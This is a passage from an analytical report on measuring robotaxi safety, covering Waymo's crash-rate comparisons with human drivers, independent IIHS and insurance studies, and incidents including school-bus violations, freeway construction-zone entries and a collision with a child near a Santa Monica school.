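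Criteria for separate groups also seem to need even more data than a criterion for the total. If one road death in 20 were a cyclist's, showing that cyclists were no worse off would take about 20 times as many miles, or 4.4 billion. Koopman and Widen's requirements avoid part of this problem because some of them concern conduct. A regulator can object to software that rolls through stop signs without waiting for billions of miles of data. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that repeatedly crashes at emergency scenes. Public pressure forces the manufacturer to fix the software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse.

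A developer might also argue that almost any large change in traffic will make somebody slightly worse off, so a strict ban on shifting risk could block a vehicle that saves thousands of lives. The British draft would have vehicles avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, whereas a 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more harm than before. Under the British wording, somebody still has to decide how many additional injuries to cyclists would be disproportionate.

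Koopman and Widen make the better case about what to require before release. Most of their additional requirements can be checked then, at least in part, but a small reduction in deaths cannot. Their list omits punctuality, which the example trip requires, and does not rank the requirements for cases where two conflict. Net risk remains essential for deciding whether a fleet should keep operating, because a car can pass every review of its conduct and still injure more people than human drivers do.

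## What fleet crash and service records show

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, researchers can calculate its crash rate from its recorded crashes and miles instead of forecasting it, and compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so most of the evidence concerns one company.

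### How to compare crash rates

Waymo updates its own comparison every few months. The method has six steps:

1. Count the miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Through June 2026, Waymo had 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.
2. Count the crashes with a given outcome, such as an injury, whoever was at fault. The Standing General Order, a federal reporting rule, requires companies to report these crashes to NHTSA.
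3. Work out a human benchmark. This is the number of human-driven cars in police-reported crashes divided by the miles that people drove, in the same counties and on the same types of road.
4. Adjust the benchmark for place. Dense districts have higher crash rates, so the districts where Waymo drives most get the most weight.
5. Correct for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that these are 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the correction amounts to dividing the injury benchmark by 0.68.
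6. Multiply the benchmark by the fleet's miles. The result is the number of crashes to expect from human drivers over the same distance.

A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, though it is often mistakenly compared with the rate of crashes. In 2022, vehicles in the United States drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police reported about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average would look over 70 per cent more dangerous if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

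Waymo counts a crash only if there was contact with its car, because police data leave out vehicles that made no contact. If the example taxi brakes hard for the van, these figures would not include a neck strain to the passenger or a crash between two cars behind the taxi.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo publishes the reductions as percentages and as numbers of crashes (55, 357 and 841 fewer). The other counts in the table follow from these. The intervals are at the 95 per cent confidence level and treat the benchmark as exact.

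| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first row shows 55 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. The expected number was therefore 55 / 0.948, or about 58, so three crashes occurred. The city figures imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

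The interval is wide because three is a small number. A fleet whose long-run average over this distance was 8.8 serious crashes would still have three or fewer 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right)=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda\approx 8.8$$

The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit of 0.6. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a range of 1 to 15 per cent of the human rate.

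Individual cases can also change the estimated reduction in serious crashes. Two more such crashes would lower it from 95 to 91 per cent. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police recorded it as serious in their report, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

Waymo's estimate of the reduction in serious crashes has risen with each recent update, from 92 per cent after 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94 per cent after 220 million in June (Waymo, 2026). The June figure of 47 fewer crashes implies three serious crashes, as the March figure did, so the latest rise reflects about 51 million more miles without another. At its earlier rate, the fleet would have averaged 0.7 serious crashes over that distance. It had about an even chance of having none, so the rise is no evidence that the driving improved.

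Results for single cities need similar care. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, but they would have none about 15 per cent of the time by chance.

All these comparisons concern surface streets. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to assess separately. Waymo does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway miles. If a tenth of them were on freeways, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to 52, and the reduction would still be 94 per cent. The uncertainty therefore hardly affects the results for surface streets, but those results are not evidence about freeways.

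The rates imply that a Waymo car making the 9 km example trip would be in an injury crash about once in 270,000 trips, compared with about once in 47,000 for a human driver.

### Which crashes the fleet avoids

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied this method to 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Their study passed peer review, but Waymo supplied the mileage and lists the study among its own publications. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions with injuries (interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer with airbag deployments (76 to 98 per cent). It did not do significantly worse than human drivers on any crash type.

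The June 2026 figures have the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes (88, compared with 169 expected), which now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, checked Waymo's record using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

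A set of 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 covers 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash. Reviewers read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 159 met that test, including doubtful cases, and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymo cars.

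Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers did. Adjusting for this by applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67 per cent, which is almost the same.

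In the study's two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times. This rate was 40 per cent below the human one, but the interval extends from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. There were three crashes with cyclists, too few to judge, and the true rate could be anything from 62 per cent below the human rate to almost four times as high.

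Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to test such descriptions. In 20 of the 112 crashes where the data fields recorded an airbag deployment, the description omitted it. The points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them, because it followed the operators' wording. Teoh and colleagues used the airbag field directly, which avoids the problem of omitted deployments, but the operators' wording may still mislead human readers about which vehicle struck the other.

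Jang also compared the mix of crash types between driverless vehicles and human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one car turns across the path of an oncoming one, made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. This fits Waymo's results by crash type. But the mix is not evidence of a low crash rate, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

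### How much depends on the benchmark

In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate only 35 per cent below the human rate, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The gap is even wider in Austin, but the IIHS study counted only two driverless Waymo crashes there. The two comparisons use different outcomes, years and human benchmarks. The table shows human-driven cars in injury crashes per million miles, with the IIHS rates before and after the 32 per cent correction that Waymo uses.

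| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

After the correction, the benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS's. This is probably because the IIHS rate covers a wide region including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

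The San Francisco benchmark has a large effect on the result because the city accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers. With the corrected IIHS rate for San Francisco, the expected total would be about 625, and the overall reduction would be 71 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's benchmark probably better reflects the streets its cars use, but the reduction is large with either.

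The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would require their mileage, which nobody records. A rough test is to suppose that impaired drivers cause half of all injury crashes in almost no miles. Removing them would then halve the benchmark, and Waymo's injury rate would still be 64 per cent below it.

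#### Empty cars

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so a crash can hurt fewer people. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. 81 per cent of the crashes involving empty cars had no reported injuries, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. Among the more severe crashes that Jang analysed, 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

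Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Driving without passengers still adds traffic. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, it has 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, 64 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo's page gives the break-even point as an 80 per cent increase in total mileage, an arithmetic error that understates the company's case. At 18 per cent of the human rate, Waymo cars would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

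### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have compared third-party liability claims instead of crashes. People make these claims when they blame the driver and want compensation, so the figures partly reflect fault. They also cover damage to other people's property, such as a scraped parked car, which belongs to the third-party condition.

A first study found 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no claims for bodily injury. A second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results against two human benchmarks, one for all drivers and one for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance:

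| Claims | Reduction against all drivers | Against drivers of recent cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The second benchmark addresses Koopman and Widen's objection that a fleet may look safe only because its cars are new. Judging by the percentages, drivers of recent cars had about 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

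The study is not independent of Waymo, which published it. Three of the study's six authors (Gode, Scanlon and Victor) also wrote the 56.7-million-mile crash study. Waymo describes the second claims study as still under peer review, and that study covers less than a tenth of the company's present mileage.

### Other operators

Crash counts without mileage cannot show how safe a fleet is. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Ten such crashes would be far worse than human driving over one million miles, but much better over ten million. Companies must report crashes but not miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for Zoox or Tesla. The federal reporting rule does not cover driving in China, so these data give no rate for Chinese operators either.

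Researchers could once compare two companies, because Waymo and Cruise both reported their driverless miles to California regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, though each had driven only about a million miles or less. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

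### What the mileage settles about deaths

In a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of thumb for simulated runs without a failure, three divided by the rate, also applies to miles. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate.

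Waymo has almost reached the lower figure, but this does not settle the question. The calculation assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo reports deaths only within its category of serious injury or worse. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where the fleet has driven little or not at all.

The IIHS data provide a closer benchmark. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal-crash involvements in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none, its rate would be at least 38 per cent below the human rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If it had one, its rate would be at least 7 per cent below, with the same confidence. If it had two, the data could not rule out a rate higher than that of human drivers.

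Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical test of deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since the two often result from similar crashes. But a fleet could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that causes deaths. At about four million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 40 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, so a precise figure for deaths would require a larger fleet or combined data from several companies.

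### Leading and lagging measures

Leading measures, such as traffic infractions, give results sooner than lagging measures, such as deaths, because they count more frequent events. The rule of about 96 events shows how much frequency matters:

| Event | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 140 million |
| Crash with airbag deployment | 0.29 | 330 million |
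| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.011 | 8.7 billion |

Large differences also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor events.

Besides traffic infractions, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list two leading measures: "roadmanship", a combined measure of driving ability, and disengagements, when a person takes over from the automated system. They want measures to be valid, feasible, reliable and impossible to manipulate, but a company can lower its disengagement count by telling test drivers to intervene less. The count also loses its meaning after release, because driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over.

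A frequent event is a useful measure only if it predicts the harm, and minor collisions may not. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Injury crashes are also an imperfect guide to serious ones. If serious crashes had fallen by 82 per cent, as injury crashes did, Waymo would have had about ten instead of three. A prediction based on injury crashes would therefore have overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, and it could underestimate another fleet's.

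### Past software and past roads

Waymo's figures combine every software version since its driverless service began. Recent versions have the most influence, because about 79 per cent of the miles were driven after January 2025. But a short-lived fault would barely change the figures. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, it would add about five to the total of 183. Reviewers therefore have to assess each release before it is deployed.

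Separate figures for shorter periods help reveal lasting changes. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

The best evidence that Waymo's crash record carries over to new places comes from Atlanta. In the other four areas, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, it would have had about six in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and it had about seven. Atlanta's streets differ from those of the other cities, but all of these cities have little snow, so a winter in Minneapolis would be a much bigger change.

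Waymo's experience on freeways shows the risk of drawing overly broad conclusions from the crash record. The Los Angeles Times reports that California banned Waymo from freeways after its taxis entered a closed construction zone, among other incidents. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. A crash rate therefore could not have revealed the problem, even if it had covered freeways.

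Insurers face the same difficulty when a fleet enters a new area. Their usual method is credibility weighting, which combines a short local record with a longer one from elsewhere. Suppose a fleet has two injury crashes in its first million miles in a new city, and the insurer gives this local record a weight of 20 per cent. The estimate is then

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.67 \approx 0.94$$

injury crashes per million miles. The weight expresses a judgement about how similar the new city is to the old ones. For another dry city with ordinary streets, relying mainly on the old record is reasonable. For snow or freeways, the insurer should give it much less weight.

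### Punctuality, obstruction and citations

Neither Waymo's safety page nor the federal crash files give the share of passengers who arrive on time, the number of unplanned stops per mile, the delay to emergency vehicles, or a comparison of traffic citations per mile between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. The crash and insurance studies do not measure these either. The table shows who could supply each figure and what would make a comparison difficult.

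| Measure | Who has the data | Difficulty of comparing with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips within the promised time | The operator | Ride-hailing companies would have to publish the same figure for similar routes and hours |
| Unplanned stops per million miles | The operator | Nobody routinely counts how often human drivers block a lane |
| Minutes of delay to emergency vehicles per million miles | Emergency services, with the operator's mileage | Crews may not record brief delays by ordinary cars |
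| Citations per million miles | Police and courts, with the operator's mileage | The count depends on how closely police watch each group |

The arrival condition should be the easiest to report, because the operator knows the promised time and the arrival time of every trip. If 5 per cent of passengers arrive late, a random sample of 10,000 trips gives the rate to within about half a percentage point. Waymo provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so it has ample data.

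An operator could make almost every trip punctual by promising 40 minutes instead of 25. Publishing the median trip time alongside the share of late arrivals would expose such overcautious promises. It would also show how much time passengers lose when a taxi has to avoid freeways.

According to Waymo's page, its analysis includes any collision that results when a car stops unexpectedly in the road. The figures therefore leave out obstruction without a collision, such as a taxi blocking a junction for ten minutes or the ambulance's forty-second delay. Because a stationary car is unlikely to injure anyone, a fleet could even improve its crash record by stopping more often and holding up more people.

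A city could measure how long the taxis delay ambulances by matching the ambulances' position logs with the fleet's. It would need to count every encounter, including those in which the taxi made way correctly, because ten blocked ambulances would be a poor record in 100 encounters but a good one in 100,000.

Citation rates can mislead even when the counts are accurate. Suppose robotaxis break a rule one-fifth as often as human drivers, but police are ten times as likely to notice and cite them. The robotaxis would receive twice as many citations per mile. If police instead found it harder to cite a car without a driver, citation rates would understate how often robotaxis break rules compared with human drivers. A fairer comparison would apply the same formulas to drone recordings of robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for human traffic in Germany,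 and would count violations whether or not police saw them.

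## What incidents and enforcement cases show

Drone recordings could show how often a fleet breaks a rule, but not why. Reports on single incidents often explain why, because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, investigates incidents and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate.

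### School buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA found that the car had passed the bus's crossing arm close to students who were getting off, then the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA knew of only this incident, but it considered earlier ones likely because the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. This inference is reasonable because if, for example, one violation in 20 were broadcast, a single broadcast would suggest about 20 violations.

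School districts soon documented more violations. The Straits Times reports 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Both districts reported violations to the police, who cited the company, according to Education Week (2026). The Los Angeles district had no documented violations.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The fault came from a combination of old and new software, so tests of each part alone could have missed it.

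The filing also gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm folds in. Waymo finds this case through its own monitoring, and nobody cites the company |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair on all affected cars |
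| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this fault, from 25 September to 14 November. It repaired the cars before the recall because it owns all of them and had no other owners to notify. The recall mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall and whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested.

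#### A violation with a different cause

Violations continued after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the repair. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up students. The car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

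The software had made the right decision before the agent overruled it, so changing its priorities could not have prevented this violation. Waymo could instead have let the agent's answer make the car more cautious but never less. The car would then have waited until its own cameras showed that the arms had folded in. But a car that mistook an ordinary parked bus for a school bus with its arm out could wait a long time, because the agent could not correct it.

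Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The bus's cameras photograph vehicles that fail to stop, so the district had a record of the violation that did not depend on Waymo.

The school bus incidents in Austin and Atlanta therefore had at least two causes, or three if Waymo is right that the signals were not visible from the Atlanta car's angle of approach.

Waymo also tested its cars with real buses. In a trade article among the papers of the Oregon Legislature, the man who supplied the buses describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. He says "another two or three violations" followed. The test was too small to rule out further violations. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the session would include 240 approaches. Even if the cars stopped every time, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that they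 fail on fewer than about 1.25 per cent of approaches.

#### What "most came after the fix" means

NHTSA's inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles is a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency opened it on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

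Most of the incidents happened after the repair, so the repair did not end the problem. The incident rate could still have fallen, because the later period was longer and the fleet was growing. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the repair and 60 after. The table compares two possibilities, using rough estimates of how far the fleet drove during school weeks.

| Period | School weeks | Million miles a week | Incidents | Incidents per million miles |
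|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 9 | 2 | 40 | 2.2 |
| After it, if incidents continued until November 2026 | 36 | 3 | 60 | 0.6 |
| After it, if incidents stopped in March 2026 | 12 | 2.5 | 60 | 2.0 |

If the incidents continued until November 2026, the repair could have cut the rate by about three-quarters. If they stopped in March, the repair changed little, and something Waymo did later solved the problem. Publishing the date of each incident would show which is closer to the truth.

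Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 would fit the second possibility. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act, and the first known case in the recall filing led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The statement is encouraging, but a count of violations per 1,000 encounters with school buses would be much better evidence.

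### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for ongoing construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, saying his car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he also described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

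Waymo again stopped freeway driving the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or recognised it but prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

These causes need different fixes. A car that does not recognise a row of cones needs better perception, while one that enters the closed lane to escape another hazard needs a different priority order, as did the cars that moved off to avoid impeding a school bus. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The company also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in such zones, prepared better for planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help.

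All the cars had the new software by 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, they began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that they began on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

#### The California order

The repair lasted about four months at most. Associated Press reporter Kelety (2026) describes two later incidents in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

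The patrol was conducting a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them, so that a crew could clear debris from the road. The Waymo car passed the stopped traffic and tried to go around the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked its path with their vehicles. A human driver would probably understand from the flashing lights and the line of stationary cars that nobody was supposed to pass. No sign or traffic light states that rule, so the software has to infer it from what the officers do.

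On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

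Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company as describing the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

Waymo's reply addresses the safety condition, but the DMV acted on the risk to workers and the cars' failure to respect closures. The DMV did not have to wait for an injury, which is clearly the better policy for workers behind the cones. Measures in April and a recall in June had failed to prevent the November incidents, so the DMV had good reason to demand evidence of performance as well as another software update. Without those earlier failures, the incidents might have justified a smaller response, such as a ban on driving near known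 closures.

Tests with a specialist on board could supply that evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, somebody has to judge whether the car would have entered.

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the ban could also change the routes, length and cost of passengers' rides. The ban protects the workers, but if a trip takes 25 minutes by freeway and 40 on city streets, a passenger who was promised 25 minutes will arrive 15 minutes late. An operator that depends on freeways therefore has to change its promised times when it loses access to them.

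### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and from a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. On the next street, five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road, passing between that car and the large SUV ahead. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

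Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology.

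The comparison is a demanding test of reactions. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano et al., 2023) explains that Waymo's model comes from near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the conflict, and that no real driver can stay this attentive all the time. But because the model puts the human in the same situation, it tests how well a driver reacts after a child appears, not whether the driver should have been going more slowly before.

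Philip Koopman made this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for an emergency stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. He added that young drivers have faster reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said Waymo should release its video so others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

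#### How much a lower speed would have helped

Waymo's own figures allow a rough check of Koopman's argument. Under constant braking, a car's squared speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to no more than 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by at least

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl if she had appeared at the same distance and the response time and braking had been the same.

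A lower speed would also have helped the modelled human driver. If the car had the example taxi's response time of 0.3 s and braking of 8 m/s², Waymo's account implies that the girl appeared about 5.4 m ahead of it. The modelled human would have taken about a quarter of a second longer to respond, but would still have stopped in time from about 13 mph. On these assumptions, driving 4 mph slower would have made up for a human's slower reactions, so Koopman's objection is well founded.

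The car was probably driving legally. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) before it. A rule to follow the posted limits exactly would have let the car speed up just as it passed a line of cars that children might get out of.

#### Can a careful standard be fair?

The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* (2026) supports holding driverless cars to the standard of a professional driver, but describes several problems with it. If nobody defines reasonable caution in advance, every crash can become evidence that the car should have been more careful. Companies might then keep their cars away from busy streets, where they would have to defend each incident. A higher standard could also delay cars that are already safer than the average driver.

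The risk of hindsight is small in this case, because the school, the hour and the queue of cars were all visible before the girl ran out. The article proposes fixed rules for places where the need for caution is obvious, such as school zones, with a commitment by regulators not to treat every bad outcome as the car's fault. An engineer could write such a rule as a formula:

always (if a school is within 100 m and it is drop-off time, then speed ≤ 15 mph)

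The car can check this rule with a clock, a map and its wheel sensors. Driving 100 m at 15 mph instead of 25 mph takes about six seconds longer, so the rule would hardly delay a passenger or keep useful cars off the road. The objections about delay and liability apply more seriously to an open-ended duty to be careful everywhere.

When the NTSB published its preliminary account in March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause, and no other federal agency had reached a verdict. NHTSA's investigation covers more than the car's reaction. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency says it plans to examine whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits in such areas, and what this car did after the impact.

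### Obstruction and emergency services

Autonomous vehicles can also cause problems for people outside them when they stop. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which is the kind of shared failure that Koopman and Widen warn about. One stopped car may delay a few people, but dozens on the same streets can also block the detours. CBS News also mentions traffic disruption involving Waymo's cars during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

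An earlier case shows how a restriction can cause an obstruction. In April 2024, a Waymo car on its way to its depot in San Francisco pulled over in an area closed off by cones beside a freeway ramp. Other Waymo cars and some human drivers followed it. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), the car could not take another route because the only way out was by freeway, where Waymo then drove only with a human at the wheel.

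Six Waymo cars got stuck at a lane closure because the only way out was a freeway they were not allowed to use. A human driver could simply have taken it. A witness described waiting several minutes, with a city bus behind that could not take the detour, until people moved the cones to let traffic through. Waymo directed its other cars elsewhere and sent a roadside team, which cleared all lanes within 30 minutes. When a regulator or an operator bans cars from certain roads, it also needs to check that the cars cannot reach a point where a banned road is the only exit.

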